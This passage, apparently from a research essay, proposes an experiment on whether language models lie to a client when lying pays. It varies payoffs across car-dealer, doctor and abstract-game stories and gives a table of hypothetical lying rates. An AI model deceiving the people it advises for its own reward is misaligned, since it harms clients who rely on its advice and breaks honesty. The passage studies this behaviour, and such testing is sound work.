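A suitable experiment would vary the story and the payoffs independently. Suppose a model advises a client on which of two products to buy. The model knows which one suits the client better, but the client doesn't. In half the runs, the adviser earns 10 if the client buys the worse product and 5 if the client buys the better one. In the other half, the amounts are swapped, so a successful lie costs the adviser 5. The prompt states that the client follows the advice 80 per cent of the time and doesn't mention deception.

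Each version would appear in several stories, such as a pushy car dealer, a hospital doctor and an abstract game. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) shows how to build such a set. Its investigation games include a corporate IT problem and a mansion mystery, with the same stages, number of locations and types of action in each. The hypothetical lying rates below show what different kinds of model would do:

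| Kind of model | Dealer, lie pays | Dealer, lie costs | Doctor, lie pays | Doctor, lie costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows incentives | 90% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Follows cues | 70% | 70% | 5% | 5% |
| Considers payoffs only in some stories | 90% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

GPT-4's cooperation rates in the business meeting and between friends resemble the last row.

Several additions would make the result easier to interpret:

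- **A comprehension check.** In a separate conversation, the researchers ask which recommendation earns the adviser more. This would catch models that misread the payoffs, as some may have done in the prisoner's dilemma.
- **Payoffs without numbers.** Huynh and colleagues propose describing each outcome only by its rank, such as "the best possible outcome". If lying still follows the payoffs, the model isn't just reacting to large figures.
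- **A client who can't respond.** In some runs the client has already bought a product and can't return it, which removes the incentive to lie.
- **Unfamiliar stories.** The researchers invent occupations and products with no obvious stereotype, and place the payments in separate documents so that the model has to combine them.

The unfamiliar stories are the hardest test to pass by following cues. A model could still pass if it had learned from human writing that advisers lie when they are paid to. But if it applied that lesson correctly to an occupation it had never encountered, and stopped lying when lying no longer brought a reward, it would be behaving like an agent that follows incentives.
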